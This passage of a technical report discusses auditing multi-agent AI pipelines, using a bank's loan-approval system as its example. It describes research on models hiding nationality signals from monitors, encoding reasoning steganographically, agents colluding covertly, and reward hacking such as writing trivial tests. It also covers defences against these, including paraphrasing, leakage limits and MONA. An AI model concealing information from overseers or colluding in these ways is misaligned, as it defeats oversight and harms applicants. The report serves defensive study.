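Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had planted themselves. In one experiment, they made a growing share of a model's reasoning unreadable to the sentinel. When the recipient and sentinel were the same 14-billion-parameter model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. A 3-billion-parameter sentinel produced negative gaps when most of the text was still readable, because it was worse at the task and so benefited more from the reasoning.

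Another experiment used models trained to track coin flips with private code words. One model used four code words, one used two, and one used none. With the four-word model as recipient, the gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew no code words and 0.29 when the sentinel was the two-word model. With the two-word model as recipient and a sentinel that knew no code words, the gap was 0.70. In the last two cases, the sentinel didn't know two of the recipient's code words, but the gaps were very different, so an auditor can't estimate the gap by counting unfamiliar words. Giving the sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap because it worked out the code words more often.

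A more capable sentinel isn't always better. When Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-5 showed larger gaps than sentinels based on GPT-4.1. They suggest that models from the same family may share tendencies that help them decode each other's text, or that stricter safeguards may limit the newer model.

Their loan experiment is the closest to the bank's situation. As in the study by Farquhar and colleagues, a model summarised an application and then decided from the summary alone. Nationality determined the "correct" decision in the training data, and a rule based on income and expenses matched that decision only 70% of the time. Training penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model still matched the "correct" decision about 90% of the time, so the summaries must have conveyed more than the applicants' finances.

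However, the normalised gap was negative, at −1. Given the summaries, the trained model and the original model, which hadn't had the loan training, both predicted the decisions correctly 88% of the time, but the summaries improved the original model's score by more. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the information was openly present in the style of the summaries, where any capable model could use it. But when they asked the two models for the applicant's nationality, the models were right only 44% and 46% of the time.

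So a gap of zero doesn't show that the bank is following its rule. The model's decisions depended on nationality, but the gap measures only what the recipient can use and the sentinel can't. Asking whether the summaries revealed nationality would have missed the problem too. An auditor could have found it by changing only the nationality on an application and comparing the decisions. In the original study by Farquhar and colleagues, longer training did eventually produce a signal that only the trained model could read.

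### What the auditor has to know in advance

To use this method, the auditor must be able to intercept the message and show it to both models, observe their decisions without causing real consequences, and see the effect before the test ends. A summary that the decider uses immediately meets all three requirements, but a note in a shared memory that some component may use next month probably doesn't meet the last one.

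The auditor also has to choose the right task and know the correct answers. Anwar and colleagues calculated the gap for two tasks using the same partly encoded reasoning. The gap was near zero when the task was to predict the answers to the problems, because the numbers were still readable. It rose sharply with the amount of encoding when the task was to detect remarks in which the model said it knew it was being evaluated. A bank that tested only whether summaries revealed income could likewise miss a signal about nationality.

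Anwar and colleagues recommend testing a range of tasks that match known threats. But they also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some possible message shows no gap on any of the listed tasks and a positive gap on another task.

Another of their theorems, which matters more for components that share state, shows that a message may be useless to its recipient during the test and become useful once the recipient learns something the test left out. This resembles the earlier example of components K and M, whose outputs reveal a secret bit only when someone sees both. If the decider can read a shared memory that the auditor doesn't reproduce, the gap may be zero in the test and positive in normal operation. The method therefore depends on knowing everything the recipient can read, just as a step-by-step audit does.

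The formula also uses the best performance each model could achieve, which the auditor can only estimate. The estimated gap will be too large if the auditor's prompts don't elicit the sentinel's best performance, and too small if the recipient underperforms, whether deliberately or not. A gap may also be positive only because the sentinel is weaker than the recipient. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several sentinels, since a gap that remains with very capable ones is better evidence of a hidden message.

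### Looking for coordination across groups of agents

An auditor can't replay messages to a recipient that belongs to another organisation. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) considers this case. In its example, agents from competing firms bid for contracts and secretly agree on who will win each round, though each bid looks reasonable. The monitor sees only messages, tool calls and their timing, and may not see those of every agent.

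Ghanem proposes combining five kinds of evidence into one score. One is whether an agent's outputs predict the outcome across many runs. Another is whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the pattern. Without collusion, an agent's identity should have nothing to do with the outcome, so a pattern that disappears after shuffling is a sign of collusion. The other three concern wording, timing and tool use. The monitor also scores control runs without collusion, and sets its threshold so that only a chosen share of them exceed it.

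Ghanem aims for false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, but he labels his results as placeholders until he has measured the real ones. The detector therefore has no measured rates yet for false alarms or missed collusion.

Even if the detector met the targets, false alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose 10 runs out of 10,000 involve collusion. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector would flag about 100 innocent runs, so even if it caught all 10 guilty ones, about ten out of every eleven alarms would be false. With a 0.1% rate, about half the alarms would be false. Setting the stricter threshold would take about a thousand control runs, which would have to resemble the innocent runs the detector later checks. This brings back part of the original difficulty of knowing what innocent behaviour looks like.

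Ghanem also reviews three earlier detectors. *Audit the Whisper* covers only a fixed family of codes, and its agents have no tools. *Colosseum* looks for signs of collusion in agents' behaviour, but nobody has evaluated it against agents that keep changing their code. The method behind NARCBench got strong results using models' internal activations. An organisation can't read the activations of models run by another organisation, but a bank could read those of open-weight models it runs itself. According to Ghanem, none of the three detectors covers agents with persistent memory.

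He also expects that below some rate of hidden communication, a monitor that observes only behaviour can do no better than chance. If he is right, better detectors would still miss very small leaks.

### What paraphrasing removes

An auditor can try to destroy hidden content, rather than look for it, by having another model reword each message before the recipient sees it. This can remove a signal in the wording, but it can't be relied on to remove one in the meaning, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning.

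Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on loan summaries with six planted signals that revealed nationality. They trained a model to make decisions from these summaries, with nationality determining the correct decision. A model that couldn't read the signal would be right at most about 70% of the time. Another model then paraphrased the summaries, following either light instructions adapted from an earlier Anthropic study or more thorough ones meant to disrupt every kind of signal.

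| Where the signal was | Correct decisions, original text | After light paraphrasing | After thorough paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

Thorough paraphrasing disrupted the signals in formatting and wording but hardly affected those in the meaning. In one case it reduced accuracy to 38%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the paraphrased text probably still carried some information about nationality.

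Thorough paraphrasing also changed the facts in 16% of the summaries checked, for example by turning yearly expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. Even for summaries without a hidden signal, the paraphrasing made a model better at approving the right applicants (74% instead of 71%) but worse at refusing the right ones (59% instead of 67%), because it tended to drop or blur unfavourable details. A paraphrase that rounded both the teacher's income of $61,468 and her expenses of $61,113 to "about $61,000" would erase the surplus on which the decision depends.

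The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, ranging from 27 to 52 points. One gap was initially too high because the sentinel had learned from summaries in a different style. When the sentinel rewrote the summaries in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. After thorough paraphrasing, the two signals carried by the meaning of the text still had gaps of 42 and 30 points.

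Paraphrasing can also aim to make hidden content readable to everyone. In the coin-flip experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the recipient's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap, mainly by making the reasoning more useful to the sentinel. An auditor would need access to the recipient and a task with known answers to train such a paraphraser.

### Does a model's reasoning depend on its exact wording?

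Paraphrasing can also test whether a model relies on a hidden code in its own reasoning. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, describes such a test at Anthropic:

1. Take 10,000 pieces of reasoning that led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in mathematics.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them.
3. Train one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model to imitate the original reasoning, and another to imitate the paraphrases.
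4. Compare the two copies on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The copy trained on paraphrases scored almost the same as the copy trained on the original reasoning. It should have done worse if the original reasoning relied on a code that the paraphrasing had destroyed. Copies that learned to write no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

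In a later discussion, Roger gave a rough upper limit on how much a code could contribute. If the paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any code, breaking all of it should reduce performance by at most five times the observed difference, or about 7 percentage points. Written reasoning as a whole improved performance by more than 50 points. The calculation assumes that the loss grows in proportion to how much of the code is broken, and Roger acknowledged that the benefit of more reasoning may level off.

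Anthropic has used the same approach on newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found no loss of performance for that model. Anthropic's 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on ruling out encoded content. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of that report, training on original and paraphrased reasoning led to nearly identical math scores of about 86%.

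Anwar and colleagues argue that such results are hard to interpret. If the two copies perform equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived the paraphrasing. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphrasing may have removed a code or damaged the reasoning. Their own light paraphrasing left three of the four signals in formatting and wording largely intact, although its instructions came from Roger's. But these signals were clean and deliberately planted, and a code that developed during training might be easier to disrupt.

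The tests make it less likely that these models need a code in their wording to solve mathematics problems. They provide much less evidence about a reader that summarises loan applications, because the content of a summary can vary in more ways and a single bit about the applicant may be enough to affect the decision.

Roger also considered paraphrasing the reasoning while the model is still working, so that the model never sees its own wording. But in an exploratory test, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered accuracy by 7%, even without any paraphrasing. Rewording messages between components doesn't interrupt the model's reasoning, but it can still change the facts in the messages.

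### When a limit on leaked bits limits harm

If small leaks are hard to detect or remove, Lampson's easier option is to limit their size. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting the number of leaked bits may not limit the harm they do. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of the customer's data, but a strategic agent can work out which fact that is and use the whole channel to leak it. For example, a single bit can reveal whether an applicant is likely to default on a loan, or whether they belong to a protected group.

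The recipient has to know which question the bit answers. According to Schroeder de Witt, agents with enough common knowledge may settle on the same question without discussing it, because it stands out as the important one. He cites several studies that found that capable agents can set up hidden channels.

He doesn't dispute the limit itself, only the conclusion that people draw from it about harm. That conclusion needs at least one of three conditions:

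- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and recipient don't have enough in common to settle on a harmful fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact available.

A random 16-digit account number has an entropy (the recipient's uncertainty) of about 53 bits, so a 10-bit message would still leave about ten trillion possibilities. Whether an applicant belongs to a group has an entropy of only 1 bit if the group includes half of all applicants, and 0.08 bits if it includes 1% of them.

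The bank would struggle to meet any of these conditions for nationality. It couldn't be confident that a language model isn't strategic, as it could with a small conventional program. Its components may all run on the same model, and so have a lot in common. Even a one-word decision, "approve" or "refuse", can carry a full bit. The 27 to 100-bit messages in low-bandwidth oversight were meant to keep out dangerous arguments, and would be far too large here.

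The capacity condition is also weaker than it looks, because a message can reveal part of a bit. The table shows how often a recipient could correctly guess whether an applicant belongs to a group containing half of all applicants. The figures follow from the binary entropy function.

| Leaked information about membership | Highest possible share of correct guesses |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 50% |
| 0.01 bits | 56% |
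| 0.05 bits | 63% |
| 0.1 bits | 68% |
| 0.5 bits | 89% |
| 1 bit | 100% |

Cutting the leak a hundredfold, from 1 bit to 0.01, cuts the recipient's advantage over guessing only about eightfold, from 50 percentage points to 6. In the earlier example of an unfair reviewer, each loan decision carried about 0.05 bits about nationality, yet approval rates differed by 25 points. A limit on leakage must therefore be far below the entropy of the secret. It must also cover all messages about the same person, because twenty messages that each leak 0.05 bits can add up to a full bit.

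One objection to Schroeder de Witt's argument is that it only describes compression, because agents that share a codebook can say a lot in a short message. He accepts this description of the mechanism and notes that classical confinement already allows for any code. He is concerned that the agents can choose what to keep according to how much harm it will do. This answers the objection, but it doesn't separate agents from ordinary programs as clearly as he suggests. A dishonest programmer could decide in advance to leak an applicant's credit score and write the program to do so. Agents, however, can choose which fact to leak while they are running, without a prior plan that somebody might find in the code.

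Quantitative information flow, a field that measures leaks by how much they benefit an adversary, also distinguishes leakage from harm. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges this but argues that the field's models specify in advance what the adversary wants, while strategic agents may choose the most damaging fact to leak.

A limit on bits restricts how much the recipient can benefit if wrong actions do the recipient no harm. A one-bit message can then at most double the expected gain, because it divides the possibilities into two cases, and the same action taken without the message would have gained at least as much as the message allows in either case. This bound doesn't hold if mistakes can harm the recipient. A burglar who doesn't know whether a house is empty may stay away and gain nothing, and one bit saying that it is empty can make the burglary worthwhile.

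Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers may have to limit harm directly, since they can't count on preventing every leak. For nationality, the bank can start with a simpler step by deleting it from applications before any model sees them. The reader could then reveal only what it can infer about nationality from other details.

Schroeder de Witt adds that measuring a leak's effects, as Anwar and colleagues do, helps only if the effects are visible in time to prevent harm. The bank can test its pipeline for unequal approval rates before it handles a real application. But if a component passes an applicant's medical diagnosis to an outsider, the leak may have no visible effect until the outsider uses the diagnosis, and by then the bank can't take it back.

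## Dependence from common models and joint training

Components can depend on each other without exchanging messages. If the bank's reader and checker run on the same model, they may misread a blurred payslip in the same way, and an auditor who compares their outputs will find that they agree. Training can also make components dependent on each other before the pipeline handles its first application, and the log of a run doesn't record how developers trained them.

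### When two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two checkers examine the same document and each misses a fault with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If their misses have correlation r, the probability is

P(both miss) = m² + r m(1 − m).

This follows from the definition of correlation. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's result has variance m(1 − m), and r is the covariance, P(both miss) − m², divided by that variance.

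| Correlation r | Both miss if m = 0.1 | Both miss if m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 0.0021 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.0051 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

With m = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the second checker catches only 45% of the faults that the first one missed, instead of the 90% it would catch if their misses were independent. The same correlation increases joint misses by a larger factor when the checkers are better. With r = 0.5, joint misses are 5.5 times as common as they would be under independence when m = 0.1, and about 50 times as common when m = 0.01.

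Two checkers' misses can be correlated even when neither checker influences the other. Suppose a fifth of all faults are hard to spot, and each checker misses a random half of those and none of the rest. Each misses 10% of all faults, but both miss 5%, giving a correlation of about 0.44. If the checkers are two copies of a model that always gives the same output for the same input, the correlation is 1, and the second copy adds nothing, even in an isolated context.

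### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel and a voter takes the majority output. With three versions, the vote is right if at least two are. The expected gain in reliability depends on the assumption that programs written independently also fail independently.

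In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

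Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson stressed that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result means that nobody can calculate the benefit of voting by multiplying the versions' failure rates, but voting may still be useful.

Testing can't always establish independence either. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must hardly ever fail. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in ten billion runs. An engineer would need many billions of runs to tell that rate from one a few times higher.

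The cost of writing several versions used to limit the method. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and people are experimenting with the method again. But if one model writes all the versions, they may have more in common than programs written by 27 different people.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

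In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models' mistakes. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other, called Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

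When two models both answered a question on Helm incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

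This measure differs from the r in the formula, which depends only on whether both checkers fail. It matters to an auditor because, when the reader and the checker both misread a payslip, comparing their outputs shows that something is wrong only if they misread it differently.

More recent models also tend to make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

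Kohli (2026) measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* how much information such a vote contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their average error varies as much as that of

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

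independent judges. The average correlation on the main set of 1,000 items was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

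Ambiguous items, whose "correct" label is debatable, could explain some of these shared errors. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli also controlled for difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, and this explained less than a seventh of the shortfall on the main set. The items may still be hard for models in ways they aren't for people.

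Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46. Prompt wording and label order made almost no difference.

### Whether different vendors' models help

The evidence suggests that using different companies' models for the reader and the checker reduces their dependence a little at best, and that auditors shouldn't treat the two as independent.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agree more on their errors, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on Helm, after allowing for other factors such as accuracy. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in the accuracy of one model in a pair had more than twice the effect of a shared company.

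Kohli's figures for whether judges fail together are similar. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, and pairs from different families 0.39. The panel contained only two same-family pairs, so the difference is uncertain. But the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers compared its choices with reference labels. The table gives their results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for such judges. "Frontier" refers to the six more capable commercial models.

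| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

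The GPT, Claude and Grok models come from three companies, yet they shared errors 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The two-checker formula gives a similar ratio, about 7.4, for two judges with an 8% error rate and a correlation of 0.56. Among the six frontier models, those from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Gemini models. These estimates are rough because a judge with 92% accuracy makes only about 32 errors in 400 pairs.

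Combining strong and weak models lowered the correlation much more. Between a frontier model and an open-weight one, it averaged just 0.07. When two checkers have different miss rates m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

At the average accuracies in the table, two frontier judges from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3% of pairs, while a frontier judge and an open-weight judge would both be wrong on about 4.8%. The weaker, open-weight judge would therefore expose slightly more of the frontier judge's errors than a second frontier judge would. But it makes so many errors of its own that it would disagree with the frontier judge on about 35% of pairs, compared with about 11% for two frontier judges, so the auditor would have about three times as many disagreements to settle.

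More independence doesn't always make a majority vote more accurate either. The mixed panel did worse than GPT, Claude and Grok on RewardBench but better on 300 pairs about safety (71.3% to 68.0%).

A checker on a different model may also be biased towards the component it checks. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models with

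κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is how often the two models would give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. κ adjusts for c_exp because accurate models often agree just by being right. A κ of zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, one Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. In a separate comparison of 130 models, similarity between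 models from different developers rose with their capability.

Hossain and colleagues found another reason to be careful with average correlations. When they changed the reference labels so that a subgroup of judges with a common bias was wrong more often, the panel's majority verdicts became less reliable. Yet the average correlation between the votes of all ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which would suggest a more independent panel. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), an average over all cases can also miss the benefit of adding a check that doesn't use a language model, because such a check may help mainly on a small group of cases where one vote can change the result.

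The bank can test its own checkers more directly by planting known faults in documents and counting how often both miss the same one. If each checker misses 10% of 200 planted faults, the expected number of joint misses is about two if the misses are independent and eleven if their correlation is 0.5. For some steps, the bank can also use a different kind of checker. A conventional program that subtracts expenses from income may have bugs, but its errors are unlikely to coincide with a language model's arithmetic mistakes.

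### Traits that pass through training data

Developers often train one model on another's outputs, and this can make the two alike in ways that the outputs don't reveal. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. Start with a model, GPT-4.1 nano, and instruct one copy, the teacher, to love owls.
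2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard any output containing anything other than numbers and basic punctuation.
3. Train another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The other four animals and five trees in the experiment gave similar results. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without such an instruction didn't change in this way.

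Misalignment also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a GPT-4.1 teacher to write insecure code, which earlier research had found to make models behave badly in general. They removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output and trained a student on the rest. Almost 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, for example by endorsing violence. The rate was below 1% for students whose teachers had been trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

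In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers and no sign of misalignment. About 8% of the answers from the student trained on these solutions were still misaligned. An auditor could have read every solution without finding the trait.

The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. A student built on a different model didn't reliably pick up the teacher's preference. The one exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly began from the same initial weights.

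A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights θ, and that the teacher takes a small training step Δ. The student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all. If J is the matrix showing how the model's outputs on those inputs change with its weights, and imitation means reducing the squared difference between outputs, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the two steps is therefore proportional to

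Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. The student moves in the teacher's direction, or in rare cases at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. With different starting weights, the student's J would no longer match the change that produced the teacher's outputs, so the argument fails.

The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after ordinary training. In open-weight models, the effect was less consistent and didn't appear for some animals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

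A factored pipeline could meet the conditions for this effect if its developers train it on its own logs. For example, they might fine-tune the decider on the checker's past notes when both components are built on the same model. In each round of iterated amplification, X similarly learns from the answers of a team that includes copies of X.

An auditor can't use the training result as evidence that components pick up traits from messages they read while the pipeline is running, because reading a message doesn't change a model's weights. When Cloud and colleagues put the teacher's numbers into the context of GPT-4.1 nano instead of training it on them, its preferences didn't shift towards the teacher's. That test covered one small model and simple preferences, so it doesn't rule out other kinds of hidden content in messages.

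### Why a common reward makes early steps serve later ones

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different outputs, and training makes those that led to a high reward more likely. If a pipeline has two steps with rewards r₁ and r₂, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the first step according to r₁ + r₂. Training therefore makes an output in the first step more likely if it raises the second step's reward, regardless of why it does so.

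Developers usually want this, since a good summary should help the decider. But training also reinforces summaries that help the decider in ways the developers would forbid. The penalty for a bad summary, which is part of r₁, can prevent this only if whoever assigns it recognises the problem.

Farquhar and colleagues observed this in a programming task. One model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the first model had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. A step-by-step audit with the same criteria would have approved both steps, because the tests were correct and the code passed them.

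### Cutting the reward between steps

Their remedy, which they call MONA, stops rewards from flowing back to earlier steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a in step i to maximise

rᵢ(a) + E[γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …],

where E is the expected value and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with an approval score:

rᵢ(a) + Aᵢ(a).

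The approval Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. The researchers cut each training run into single steps and applied the usual update to each step separately. The model still learns to write summaries that look useful to the overseer, but training doesn't reward it for writing ones that help the decider in ways the overseer doesn't expect.

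They tested this on their two-step loan task, where nationality always gave the "correct" decision and a rule based on income and expenses gave it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision score | Well above 0.4 | About 0.4 |
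| Penalty for mentioning nationality (out of 1) | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Effect of changing only the nationality | Score fell sharply | Almost none |

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a hidden signal about nationality in the summaries. The results were similar in all five training runs with each method. Both methods used the same rewards and penalty, so the difference came from whether the reward for the decision reached the summary step.

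The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still used a hidden signal. They think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. So the bank can't assume its summaries are free of hidden signals just because it never penalised open ones.

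Freezing the decider so that it no longer learns doesn't solve the problem either. In another version, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen decider and based the summary's approval on a score of the resulting decision. The decisions again came to depend on nationality, even with single-step training, because the summary's reward depended on what the decider did with it. To avoid this, the overseer has to judge a summary before anyone knows its effects.

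### What the cut costs

In the loan task, MONA lost only the score that came from using nationality. In the programming task, it got a lower reward on the model's own tests but produced better code, as measured by tests the model never saw.

The loss in performance could be much larger on harder tasks, because an agent trained with MONA can learn a strategy only if the overseer can see the value of each step in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Such an agent would probably not have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect monitoring to catch most undesired strategies for now.

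How much performance the method loses depends on the quality of the approval. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to earn after each action, the trained model does at least as well as the expert. In a simple grid world where an agent pushes boxes into a hole, adding random errors to the approval meant that the agent often had to plan several steps ahead to complete the task. But if it planned too far ahead, it learned to block the camera that was meant to end the task after the first box.

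MONA also doesn't prevent undesired behaviour within a single step. A reader could still learn to write summaries that mislead the overseer about their quality. Even without the incentive to coordinate, a model may do so by chance or because of goals it acquired elsewhere. MONA doesn't make components' errors less correlated either.

There is less evidence about separate models that learn at the same time, because a single model both wrote the summaries and made the decisions in the main loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction in which two agents each earned rewards for buying cheaply. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored ways of coordinating but went back to competing. The researchers suspected problems with the training setup and called the results inconclusive.

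The frozen decider is the more informative case for the bank because it shows that a hidden signal can arise even if only the reader is learning. Before relying on separate checks of the two components, the bank should find out whether the reader's training reward ever depended on the decider's decisions.

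## Shared memory in agent teams and tracing failures through it

Components that share weights or were trained together are linked before a pipeline runs. They can also become linked during a run through a shared store, such as a file or memory that several agents can change. Agent teams now routinely use shared stores, and the bank would have good reasons to use one too.

### What agent teams share

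In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. Each copy ran its experiments in a separate sandbox, but they posted findings on a shared forum, exchanged code through a storage system, and sent their ideas to a remote server for scoring. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and the best performance the strong model could reach. After five more days, the nine copies had closed 97%.

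Anthropic gave each copy a different starting point because, without this, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. The forum may have contributed to the similarity, but nine copies of the same model might have had similar ideas anyway.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes how other systems share information. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, keeps a common state that steps running in parallel can read and update. ByteDance's agent application deer-flow keeps its to-do list in that state. Letta lets several agents share a block of memory and inserts the block's current text into each agent's context at every step. AutoGen instead gives each agent its own state and has agents send each other messages.

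### The case for sharing

Sharing can supply the context that isolated components lack. In the earlier example, the reader's summary left out that the teacher's contract ends in June, and the decider had no way to know. If the components shared a case file, the checker could notice the end date on the contract and add it where the decider would see it.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They tested 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. In their results, a context omission means that an agent failed to use needed information established earlier, and a contradiction means that it asserted two incompatible things or contradicted its own premises.

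| Layout | Who communicates | Context omissions | Contradictions | Trace-level error growth | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 15.8–25.2% | 12.3–18.7% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Nobody; the system joins the outputs | 24.1% | 16.8% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | All agents, in rounds of debate | 11.2% | 11.5% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator with each agent | 8.3% | 9.1% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
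| Hybrid | As centralised, plus some direct messages | – | – | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the tokens in the run records, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that isolated agents give 17 times as many wrong answers. When Kim, Gu and colleagues divided a team's failure rate by a single agent's, they got only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the averages above, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The other three layouts failed about as often as a single agent.

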